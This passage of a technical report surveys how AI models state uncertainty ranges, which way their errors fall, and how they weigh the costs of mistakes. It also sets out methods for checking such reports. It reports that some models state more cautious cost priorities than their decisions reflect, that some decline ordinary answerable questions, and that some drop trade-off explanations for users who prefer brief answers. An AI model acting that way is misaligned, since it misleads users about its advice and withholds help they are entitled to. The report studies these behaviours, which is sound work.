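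Qin and Andriushchenko got somewhat better results from extra reasoning when they supplied background information with each forecast question. The table shows how often the 90% ranges contained the answer.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | Not available | 65.0% |

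With extra reasoning, the share of Opus's ranges that contained the true value rose by about 7 percentage points but was still 17 points below its stated confidence level. Extra reasoning may help more with forecasts, where a model has evidence to weigh, than with statistics it doesn't know. In either case, longer thinking probably won't fix a model's ranges.

### Which side the misses fall on

All three studies show that the ranges are too narrow, but none counts how many true values fell below the range and how many fell above it. The ranges could be wrong mainly at one end, as the cancer specialists' were, and the coverage figures would not show it.

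Suppose the failure loads of a type of anchor bolt follow a bell curve centred on 10 kN, with a standard deviation of 1.1 kN. Two assistants each give an 80% range for the strength of one such bolt, and a tester then breaks 100 of the bolts.

| Stated 80% range | Bolts weaker than the range | Bolts within the range | Bolts stronger than the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 to 12.3 kN | 18 | 80 | 2 |
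| 7.7 to 11.0 kN | 2 | 80 | 18 |

Both ranges have perfect coverage, and they get the same interval score because they are equally wide and their misses are equally large. But a builder who reads the lower end as the load that nine bolts in ten will hold is in danger with the range that starts at 9.0 kN, because 18 bolts in 100 will fail below that load, compared with only 2 in 100 below 7.7 kN, where the other range starts. An assistant that could predict which way it was likely to be wrong would move the first range down and the second up. Widening both ranges at each end, as Epstein and colleagues did to correct their models' ranges, would leave them off-centre.

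Hobor and colleagues found a direction of error in the models' estimates, but not in their ranges. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%, so they seem to guess low when unsure how common a condition is. On those questions, most of the true values that fell outside the models' ranges were probably above them, but this can't be confirmed from the published coverage figures.

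Models can produce lopsided ranges. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of greater Montreal in 2027, it estimated 4.76 million and, without being asked, gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which extends slightly further down than up. It justified the lower end with an official projection of decline and the upper end with a continuation of recent growth. The answer is a nearly complete statement of how the estimate could be wrong in each direction, but it gives no probability for the range.

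*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) let models choose the shape of the distribution as well as its width. The models sometimes chose a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, and the researchers think they did so for quantities such as the value of start-up companies. The model o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five random records 74% of the time for health statistics, 51% for company finances and 37% for salaries. These comparisons test the centre of the distribution. The paper also scored the whole distribution, but that score doesn't show separately whether the long tail was on the correct side or the right length.

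### A test of each end separately

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, come closest to testing the direction of models' errors. They asked models for five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and checked some of the quantiles separately. In one experiment, 28 models forecast quantities such as population and territory in a simulated strategy game. In another, the models received 12 weeks of measles case counts from a US state between 1928 and 1962 and forecast the counts for the weeks that followed.

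If the forecasts had been calibrated, the true value would have exceeded the 90th percentile 10% of the time. On average across the models, it exceeded that percentile 39% of the time for the longest-range forecasts in the game and 79% of the time for measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead. The upper ends were therefore usually too low, and anyone with this record could have warned users.

More capable models set higher upper ends, which brought the share of outcomes below them closer to 90%. But these models also tended to score worse on long-range forecasts, because they sometimes projected that rapid growth would continue when it stopped, which made some of their upper ends far too high. A few huge overestimates can worsen a score more than many small underestimates. Users of such a model would need a warning that its upper figure is usually too low but, when badly wrong, may be much too high.

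The measles test was harder than most real requests because the models were not told what the numbers described. When Merrill and colleagues added that the figures were for a communicable disease, the link between greater capability and worse scores almost disappeared at 20 weeks. But naming the subject made no difference on hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the direction of its likely error, writing that a currency reform could stabilise prices, "adding downside uncertainty". It still followed the trend in its numbers, and its median was about seven million times too high.

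### Reading a range from a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain more information about its uncertainty than its reply does. FermiEval provides weak evidence for this. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 99% ranges, 64% of the ranges contained the true value. When they instead built the ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to different answers, 90% did.

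In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave an older open model, Llama-2-7B, many series of numbers to continue. They recorded the activity in its last eight layers before it wrote anything. They also had it continue each series 100 times to see how its answers varied. They then used pinball loss to train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of those answers from the recorded activity alone.

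The probe worked well on artificial series similar to those in its training. Its 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's answers, and its 95% ranges about 96%. On real data such as passenger numbers, the 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the answers when the probe was trained on other series from the same datasets, 82% when the datasets were new to it, and 68% when it was trained only on artificial series.

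Because the probe predicts each quantile separately, it could in principle show that a model's answers are lopsided. But all these percentages compare the probe's predictions with the model's answers, not with real outcomes. If a model's 100 estimates of a repair bill all fell between $90,000 and $110,000 and the bill came to $152,000, a perfect probe would still give a narrow range around $100,000. Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe's single best estimates with the true next values and found them about as accurate as the model's own, but they didn't make that comparison for the ranges. A probe can therefore remove the need to ask a model the same question 100 times, but someone still has to check the ranges against real outcomes.

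### Stated confidence in yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers

Models have improved more at stating how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers often measure this with calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market and found that all of them were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest calibration error, 12 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting had the largest, almost 40.

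*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them stated their confidence more accurately than the human tester did. Newer models weren't always better, and several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) reported the best results so far. Ibrahim and Zaki had 19 language models label texts, for example by the emotion expressed, and state their confidence each time. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median calibration errors of about 7 percentage points, compared with 17 to 33 for the other 16 models. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that, contrary to the old rule, some language models can now state trustworthy confidence in words.

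Calibration error does not show which way a model is wrong, however. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this by asking models separately for the chance that a plan would succeed and the chance that it would fail. They report that 14 of 16 models were optimistic. But their score is the sum of the two percentages, minus 100. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure scores +10, and so does a model that gives the reverse. The scores therefore show that models' answers are inconsistent, but not that the models are optimistic.

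A model that is better calibrated on questions like these may still give poor ranges for numbers. One probability describes all the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, but a range needs at least two figures, either of which can be wrong by any amount. Opus 4.5 was the best-calibrated model on the prediction-market questions, yet its 95% ranges for population statistics contained the truth less than half the time. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 may do better, but none of the tests of ranges described here included them.

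Merrill and colleagues scored the models' forecasts from the strategy game in two ways. More capable models tended to do better when scored only on whether each value would end up above a set threshold, but worse when scored on the whole range in the same forecasts.

For example, suppose two models both give a 90% chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, but the first puts the 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the second at 500,000. If 3,000 people fall ill, both models get the same score on the yes-or-no question. But a health service that stocked medicine for the 90th percentile would have bought 100 times as much if it had used the second model instead of the first.

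## Tests of whether AI models can state and follow the costs of their mistakes

Even a model with sound probabilities has to weigh one mistake against the other whenever it recommends something. An assistant could tell the woman with stomach pain, "I'm treating a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as a wasted evening," and she could decide whether she agrees. The statement would help her only if it matched how the assistant had weighed the two mistakes. Researchers can check this by working out from a model's choices how much worse it treats one mistake than the other.

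### Estimating a cost ratio from a model's choices

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) first describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition, without mentioning costs or decisions. They describe the same patient in a separate conversation and ask for a decision, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other. After doing this for many patients, they calculate the revealed cost ratio, which is the cost ratio that best explains the model's decisions given its probabilities.

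If a model always sent people to hospital above 15% and never below it, its ratio would simply be 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Real models are less tidy, and may send one patient in at 10% but keep another at home at 20%. The researchers therefore fit a logit model, which assumes that the model usually picks the option with the lower expected cost, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. For a choice between hospital and home:

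*log odds of choosing hospital = p × (cost of a false negative) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)*

The odds are the chance of choosing hospital divided by the chance of choosing home. The right-hand side is the expected cost of staying at home minus the expected cost of going. When this difference is zero, the model is equally likely to choose hospital or home.

Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of an emergency for each of 100 patients and sends 20 of them to hospital. For each of another 100 patients, it estimates a 20% chance and sends 80 of them. The log odds of being sent to hospital are −1.39 in the first group (the natural logarithm of 20/80) and +1.39 in the second. The costs that fit both groups are about 23.6 for a false negative and 4.2 for a false positive, so the revealed cost ratio is 5.7.

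Only the ratio of the fitted costs shows how the model weighs the two mistakes. If the model had sent in 40 and 60 patients instead of 20 and 80, the fitted costs would be 6.9 and 1.2, but the ratio would still be 5.7. The costs would be smaller because the choices were less consistent, not because the mistakes mattered less.

Suppose the original model's stated ratio is 20. That implies a threshold just under 5%, so the model should have sent all 200 patients to hospital. It sent only 100, so the stated ratio matches half of its decisions. Under the revealed ratio, patients at 10% would stay at home and patients at 20% would go to hospital, which matches 160 of the 200 decisions, or 80%.

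The method depends on the model acting on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the estimated ratios typically changed by no more than 2.5%. A consistent error would change the ratios more. If the model in the example always stated half the probability it acted on, its real threshold would be 30% and its real ratio only 2.3.

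### Stated costs and actual decisions

The researchers applied the method to four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer to further testing, which added the cost of deferring as a third cost to estimate. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model what the relative costs should be, once for the task in general and again for individual patients.

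The models usually overstated how heavily they weighed a missed case against a false alarm. Overstating this is more dangerous than understating it because it makes the advice sound more cautious than it is. A woman who considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a wasted evening might accept "stay at home" from the model in the example because its stated priorities match hers, even though by those priorities she should go to hospital at a 10% risk.

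The table gives the share of each model's decisions that matched each set of costs.

| Model | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for individual patients | Revealed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, High reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-5, Minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The researchers chose the revealed costs to fit these same decisions, which gives those costs an advantage. Even so, the revealed costs left between 18% and 39% of the decisions unexplained, so a single set of costs describes these models only roughly.

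Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On diabetes, the costs GPT-5 Minimal stated matched none of its decisions, while its revealed costs matched 99%. This could happen if the model nearly always deferred even when its stated costs implied it should diagnose, and the researchers report that models almost always deferred in some settings. On the other three tasks, the costs Llama stated for individual patients matched its decisions better than its revealed costs did. Some of the mismatch therefore seems to be about when to defer, rather than how to weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

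The wording of the question may also explain some of the mismatch, because the prompt asked what the costs "should be", not what costs the model used. A doctor could believe that a missed cancer should count 50 times as much as a needless biopsy, order fewer biopsies than that implies, and still have answered the question honestly. The results show that users can't rely on the stated costs to describe the advice, but models may still be able to describe their own priorities.

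There is some evidence that models can report how they weigh different considerations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as a flat buyer and a refrigerator buyer. Each person gave random weights to five features, such as ceiling height and floor area. The models saw only 50 of each person's choices and never the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, the answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights that explained the models' choices (1 would be perfect agreement). Before this training the correlation was about zero, so common sense about what buyers want can't explain the result.

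After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for imaginary people whose weights had not appeared in those examples. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had. This is encouraging, but the options had known features, and none of the choices involved weighing a missed illness against a false alarm. A correlation of 0.75 also leaves room for large errors in individual reports. A company would have to try the same training on cost ratios before it could trust the statement in the woman's reply.

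### Following costs given in the prompt

A model that can't report its own cost ratio might still follow one it is given. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt and estimated the revealed ratios again. The ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but often stopped short or went too far. They counted a result as on target if the ratio moved 80% to 120% of the distance to the requested one, measured in doublings. For a model that starts at a ratio of 4 and is told to use 16, anything from about 12 to 21 would count.

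GPT-5 High was the most likely to hit the target, GPT-5 Minimal the most likely to fall short and Llama the most likely to overshoot. Ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High, 25% for GPT-5 Minimal and a larger share for DeepSeek-R1. This happened more often with the ratio of false negatives to false positives than with the cost of deferring. A hospital that asked a model to be more cautious about missed cases could therefore have made it less cautious.

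When the researchers gave GPT-5 High its own earlier probability estimate along with the case, all of its decisions fitted a single set of costs. These costs differed from those that had fitted its decisions before, because the model now deferred less readily. An assistant that starts to show users a probability may therefore also change how it weighs different mistakes.

More recent models follow instructions about costs better, as the triage study by Yamin and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio produced similar results, so converting the ratio into a threshold was probably not the main difficulty. In that study, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and the DeepSeek V4 models were not asked to state their own cost ratios, so it is unknown whether their stated ratios would match their decisions. Neither study included a Gemini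 model.

Models have more trouble deciding whether to answer at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100. Yet the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

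The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score (adjusted for the size of the penalty) from −0.54 to −0.09, still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question. The score stayed negative because the model's stated confidence was far too high, which a correct threshold can't fix.

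A model can also seem to respond to the stakes when it is responding to something else in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Anyone who tested these models at only one threshold could have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution. Moon notes that four leading models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

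### When stakes change the probability

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tested six small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. They drew 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. They asked each model for a probability five times per case and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and the cost of each mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision.

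When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. For example, a model that put the student's risk of dropping out at 20% and withheld support would contradict itself, because the costs imply offering support above a 9% risk. Choosing at random would produce a contradiction half the time, so the worst of these models were hardly using the costs. Larger models did little better when they answered directly, but three of the six contradicted themselves only 5% to 8% of the time when they worked through the calculation step by step.

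The models also gave different probabilities once they were told the costs, although the evidence was the same. For direct answers, the researchers estimated a typical shift of 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for ordinary variation between replies. They didn't measure the direction of the shift, so it isn't clear whether high stakes made the models overstate the risk. If an assistant raised its estimate from 15% to 35% because the woman mentioned how much she feared appendicitis, and then applied her cost ratio, it would count her fear twice.

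Not every model keeps its probabilities steady when told the costs of mistakes. In the diagnosis study, adding costs to the question moved GPT-5 High's probabilities by about 11 percentage points, compared with 9 points when the identical question was repeated. Llama's moved by 22 points, compared with 10 on repetition. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. For any model that hasn't passed such a test, it would be safer to ask for the probability in a separate query, before mentioning costs.

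### Why training carried over to new subjects but less well to new wordings

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on worked examples. Each example paired the model's own original probability with the decision implied by that probability and the stated costs. They held back five subjects entirely, and in each training run they also held back two of the eight ways of describing the costs.

For five of the six models trained to answer directly, the share of decisions that contradicted the stated probability differed by no more than three percentage points between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The share was much higher with unfamiliar kinds of wording, between 16% and 43%.

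This is probably because a new subject leaves the calculation unchanged. A model that has learned to compare the cost of unnecessary support with the cost of a missed dropout can make the same comparison for an unnecessary repair and a missed breakdown. A new wording, however, can hide the two costs. Suppose a contract costs $100 and pays $1,100 if a machine breaks down. Buying it needlessly loses $100, and failing to buy it when the machine breaks down gives up a net gain of $1,000, so the threshold is again 9%. But neither amount is labeled as the cost of a mistake, and the model has to calculate the $1,000 because it doesn't appear in the question. Models did better on a new wording if their training had included another wording of the same type, which supports this explanation.

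The pattern was reversed for keeping the probability steady. New wordings increased the shift by at most two percentage points, while new subjects doubled or tripled it, because estimating a risk depends on the subject. Applying the costs depends on how someone describes them, and users will describe what they could lose in their own words, so a company should test its assistant on many phrasings as well as many subjects.

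### Noticing that a cost is missing

Users often won't mention one of the costs. To imitate this, the researchers took half of the cases and replaced the cost of a false positive, a false negative or both with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one stating how many minutes an intervention takes. Before training, models that answered directly correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of all cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%.

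Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the other five, but the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first checked for missing costs and either named them or passed the case to the second, which made the decision. Five of the six pairs were right about both the missing information and the decision in 88% to 99% of cases. The sixth did slightly worse than a single trained model.

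Advice counts as "right" here if it is consistent with the model's own probability. At a cost ratio of 10, a model that gave a real emergency a 1% chance and advised the patient to stay at home would count as right. The training makes models better at using their probabilities, but the probabilities still need checking against outcomes.

### Pricing mistakes by how serious they are

UtilityBench, the test by Lei and colleagues, gives each wrong answer its own price. It contains 15,000 questions, half of which lack the information needed for an answer. A model earns one point for a correct answer or for declining an unanswerable question. It loses 2 points for declining a question it could have answered, and loses the question's price, *L*, for a wrong answer. If the question does have an answer, the model should therefore give one when its chance of being right is at least:

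*(L − 2) / (1 + L)*

One question asks which drug is best for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, without giving a diagnosis. The penalty for a wrong answer is 14.56. When an answerable question carries that penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 81% sure. At the median penalty of 2, the threshold falls to zero, because declining is penalized as much as a wrong answer.

Accuracy on answerable questions was a poor guide to the overall score across 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 75%, but came 14th. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with 62% accuracy, mainly because it declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol for the tremor, while Gemini declined to answer. But Gemini also declined to define hearsay, a standard legal question. Extra reasoning made all four models tested with it more accurate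 on answerable questions, but MiMo V2.5's overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.69 because it declined far fewer unanswerable ones.

Half of the questions are unanswerable, so a model may score high because it declines readily rather than because it weighs consequences well. A further experiment supports this. Telling Qwen3.7 Plus to answer only if it had enough information and was confident raised its score from 0.66 to 0.77, while telling it to consider the consequences of a wrong answer barely changed it. Of the four models in this experiment, only DeepSeek V4 Flash did better with the instruction about consequences.

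The penalties for wrong answers are also open to question. Seven AI models set them by looking at questions in groups of four and choosing the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Six of the seven were among the 20 models under test, although the top-scoring model was not one of the seven. As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The two rankings agree reasonably well on which mistakes are worse, but this doesn't confirm that a particular mistake deserves a penalty of 14.56 points rather than 5.

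UtilityBench measures whether a model is more careful when the stakes are high, but not whether it can identify the more harmful mistake, because each question has the same penalty for every wrong answer. This is its main limitation for error-direction reports. If a question asked for the strength of an anchor bolt that holds 10 kN, answers of 6 kN and 14 kN would lose the same number of points, although the low answer wastes money and the high one could bring down a ceiling.

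### What an assistant can supply now

Models readily describe consequences in words. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When the assistant's memory held nothing relevant, the models almost always explained the trade-off, and they chose for the user without explaining it in at most 3% of answers. When the memory contained a preference for short answers, a Gemini model chose for the user 38% of the time and a DeepSeek model 33%. A user who once asked for brevity may never learn that there was a trade-off, so an assistant should keep at least one sentence about it.

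In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical cases in which reasonable doctors could disagree. The models often mentioned the values on both sides, yet made nearly the same decision every time, even on cases that sharply divided the doctors. A patient who reads such a balanced explanation could easily miss that the model reliably favors one side.

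A cost ratio is harder for an assistant to supply. It can calculate the break-even ratio from its probability, and the woman can compare that with her own priorities. But on present evidence, it shouldn't tell her what ratio its advice reflects unless someone has measured that ratio from its decisions. A company could measure the ratio and give the assistant the result, or instruct the assistant to use a chosen ratio and check that it does.

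An assistant can also ask users how bad a mistake would be for them. The small models needed training to notice when this information was missing, and nobody has run the same test on the leading models. Even if they passed, users' answers would be unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) points out that people often answer questions about their tolerance for financial risk differently when asked again, for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as mood. It also cites a finding that these answers affect a language model's advice about three times as much as they affect human advisers' advice.

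An assistant can limit this problem by asking only which side of the break-even ratio the user is on. At a 15% risk, the advice stays the same if the woman's answer changes from 10 to 20, but reverses if it changes from 8 to 4.

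## How a statement about error direction can be elicited and checked

The experiments on forced-direction questions and on stated costs suggest that an assistant simply told to say which way it might be wrong would often give a sensible-sounding but wrong answer. It would be safer for a company to ask for each part of the report separately, in an order that keeps one part from distorting another, and to save the figures so that someone can later compare them with what happened.

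### Asking for the parts in order

Statisticians have long turned specialists' judgments into probability distributions. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) accepts that such judgments are subjective but argues that people should make them as scientifically as possible. Much of this practice also applies to AI models.

The assistant should give its probability or range before anyone mentions the stakes. Feelings about the consequences can mislead human experts, according to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, and some models' probabilities also change when the prompt includes the stakes. In a diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues found that probabilities from a plain question were a better guide to what a model believed than probabilities from a prompt that specified the stakes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a suitable prompt,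 which describes the patient, asks how likely the condition is, and requires one number for "no" and one for "yes".

Users often mix facts with fears, as in "I've had stomach pain since lunch and I'm terrified it's my appendix." The app should include the symptoms and medical history in the probability query and save the fear for the later question about how bad each kind of error would be.

For a quantity, the assistant could give the 10th, 20th, 50th, 80th and 90th percentiles. The 10th and 90th form an 80% range. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked medical experts for 80% ranges because people tend to make their ranges too narrow, and the problem is typically smaller at that level. An 80% range is also quicker to check than a 95% range, because about 10 in 100 outcomes should fall beyond each end of it, compared with only two or three for a 95% range.

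Some studies let the expert choose the confidence level. In *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia*, experts gave a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, then said how confident they were that the range contained the true value. The researchers rescaled each side separately to an 80% range, so a lopsided range stayed lopsided. This would probably work less well with AI models, since the ranges in FermiEval hardly changed with the requested confidence level. Estimates at fixed percentiles are also easier to check and correct.

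The answers should be numbers because models and people use hedging words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models tend to attach a higher probability to "unlikely" than people do. A patient who reads that a side effect is unlikely may therefore expect a smaller risk than the model estimated.

The company also has to test the form of the question. Renda and colleagues compared asking directly, asking for quantiles, and asking for a mean and spread. In their summary of that work, Hobor and colleagues call the gains from changing the method modest. But even a seemingly harmless addition to the question can increase error. Jhang found that the extra error from weighted estimates came from asking for the weights. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 percentage points.

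Next, the assistant should say what would make its answer too high and what would make it too low. It can answer "nothing specific" to either. If a reason is based on something the assistant already knows, such as surgery the user has mentioned, the assistant should adjust its estimate to account for it. The remaining reasons go in the report, and they depend on facts the user may know or could find out.

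Writing out reasons could shift the estimate. Cho and Koshiyama found that GPT-5.4's estimates differed by about 20 percentage points depending on whether they added a favourable or an unfavourable sentence to a scenario. Some of that difference was reasonable, because the sentences contained relevant facts such as a founder's experience. But when a model lists everything that could go wrong, it gets no new information, so the company should keep the original figure unless the reasons include something the original estimate didn't account for.

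The assistant should only then ask how much harm each mistake would do to the user. A treasurer may have exact figures, while a patient may only be able to say whether the ratio of the two harms is above or below the break-even point. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant can state the harms it has assumed. Ordinary software should then calculate the action threshold or pick the right percentile, because models sometimes misapply figures they have just read. Finally, the model should write up the result.

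### One complete report

Suppose the company with the repair bill has a leaking warehouse roof, and the treasurer says that a dollar short costs four times as much as a dollar left over. A plain confidence statement would be: "The repair will cost about $100,000, and I'm fairly confident in that estimate." A full error-direction report could read:

> I suggest setting aside about $152,000, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the bill will be higher. The bill is as likely to be above $100,000 as below it, but a bad surprise could be much bigger than a good one. There is a one-in-ten chance that it will be below $53,000 and the same chance that it will be above $190,000. It will be higher if the roofers find rotten timber, and lower if they only need to replace the flashing. I chose $152,000 because you said a dollar short costs you four times as much as a dollar left over. If they cost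 you the same, I suggest $100,000 instead. The $152,000 already includes a safety margin. I based these figures on reasoning about your roof because I have no record of how similar estimates turned out.

If the percentiles are sound, following the full report instead of holding $100,000 would save the company about $340 on average. The full report is also easier to act on, because the treasurer can have someone look at the timber before deciding.

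It is long for a chat reply, and many users would want only this: "Set aside $152,000, which leaves a one-in-five chance of a higher bill. I'm assuming a shortfall costs you four times as much as a surplus." The assistant can give the rest when they ask. The company should store the full set of percentiles either way, with the date and model version, because every check described below needs them.

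### Counting misses at each end

Once the bills arrive, the simplest check is to count how many fell outside the range on each side:

*lower miss rate = bills below the stated 10th percentile / all bills*

*upper miss rate = bills above the stated 90th percentile / all bills*

If an assistant gives 80% ranges for bills, about 10% of the bills should fall below their ranges and about 10% above. Suppose that of 100 bills, 6 fell below and 22 above. If the limits were accurate, chance alone would usually put between 5 and 16 bills beyond each one, so the lower limit may be fine, but the upper limit is almost certainly too low. The usual coverage figure, the 72% of bills that fell within their ranges, would show only that the ranges were too narrow.

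For probabilities, the equivalent is a calibration check. The company should do it separately for low and high probabilities, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Testing a stated direction

Sometimes an assistant comments on an estimate that it can't change. For example, it might say that the final bill for a roof will probably be higher than the roofer's quote. A sign test can show whether such statements are right more often than guesses would be. If the assistant were guessing, each statement would have a 50% chance of being right, so the number of correct statements would be distributed like the number of heads in the same number of coin tosses.

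The number of cases needed depends on how often the assistant is really right. If that share is *q*, a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the skill needs about this many:

*n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²*

The test needs about 47 resolved cases if the assistant is right 70% of the time, and the assistant would have to get at least 31 of them right to pass. If it is right only 55% of the time, the test needs about 780 cases, which may take a small company many years to collect. The cases also have to be independent, unlike the 16 variations of each case in the ChatGPT Health study.

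Beating a coin toss isn't enough, because an assistant can do that by always naming the same direction. Suppose 140 of 200 final repair bills were higher than quoted. An assistant that always said "higher" would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about individual repairs. A second assistant that chose a direction for each repair separately and got 150 right, or 75%, would look clearly better than chance.

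The two assistants differ only where the second one said "lower". Suppose it did so 50 times and was right in 30 of those cases. The always-higher assistant was right in the other 20. Fifty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so there is little evidence that the second assistant knew which bills would come in low. The fixed rule is still useful to the company, which can add a margin to every quote. For a fair comparison, the company should choose the fixed direction from earlier cases, before it sees the new ones.

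### Scoring a percentile

Counting misses shows how often a limit failed, but not by how much, and an assistant can pass the count with limits that are useless in individual cases. It could state an absurdly low 90th percentile for one repair in ten and an absurdly high one for the rest. A scoring rule called pinball loss catches this. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, define it for a stated quantile *q*, a probability level *τ* (0.8 for the 80th percentile) and an outcome *y*:

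*loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q*

*loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is at or below q*

With the stated 80th percentile of $152,000, a bill of $180,000 gives a loss of 0.8 × 28,000 = 22,400, and a bill of $120,000 gives a loss of 0.2 × 32,000 = 6,400. Each dollar above the 80th percentile counts four times as much as a dollar below it, just as a shortfall does for this company.

An assistant gets the lowest expected loss by stating the percentile it really believes, for the same reason that the company should hold the 80th percentile of its possible bills. If *F*(*q*) is again the probability that the bill is no higher than *q*, raising *q* by one dollar changes the expected loss by:

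*(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ*

Raising the figure therefore reduces the expected loss while *F*(*q*) is below *τ* and increases it once *F*(*q*) is above *τ*, so the expected loss is lowest at the true quantile. For the roof, reporting the true 80th percentile, $152,000, gives an expected loss of about 18,800. Reporting $100,000 instead would increase the expected loss to about 25,600, and reporting $190,000 would increase it to about 21,000.

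A single score means little, since even a perfect forecaster will have a large loss when a bill is unusually high. The company should average the scores over many repairs and compare the result with a simple alternative, such as using the 80th percentile of last year's bills every time. If the assistant can't beat that, its reasoning about individual roofs isn't improving its forecasts.

### Correcting each end from past errors

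If the upper limits of past ranges were too low, the company can raise the upper limit of the next one. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use errors on earlier cases to calculate how far to move a range. These methods don't require the original range to be accurate.

Suppose the company has the bills for 19 past repairs of similar size, along with the assistant's 10th and 90th percentile estimates for each. Four bills exceeded their 90th percentile estimates, by $62,000, $31,000, $18,000 and $9,000. One bill was $2,000 below its 10th percentile estimate, and the next closest was $5,000 above its own. To correct the upper end, the company subtracts the 90th percentile estimate from each bill and ranks the 19 results from smallest to largest. For a 10% miss rate, it takes the result ranked 0.9 × (19 + 1), or 18th, which is $31,000, and adds it to the assistant's next 90th percentile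 estimate.

For the lower end, it subtracts each bill from the stated lower end and again takes the second-largest result, which is −$5,000. This is negative because only one bill fell below the range, and it means the lower end was too low and should rise by $5,000. If the assistant's next range is $70,000 to $140,000, the corrected range is $75,000 to $171,000.

The more common version of the method moves both ends outwards by the same amount. For an 80% range, that amount would be $9,000, the fourth-largest miss on either side, and the range would be $61,000 to $149,000.

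| Correction | New range | Past bills still above | Past bills still below |
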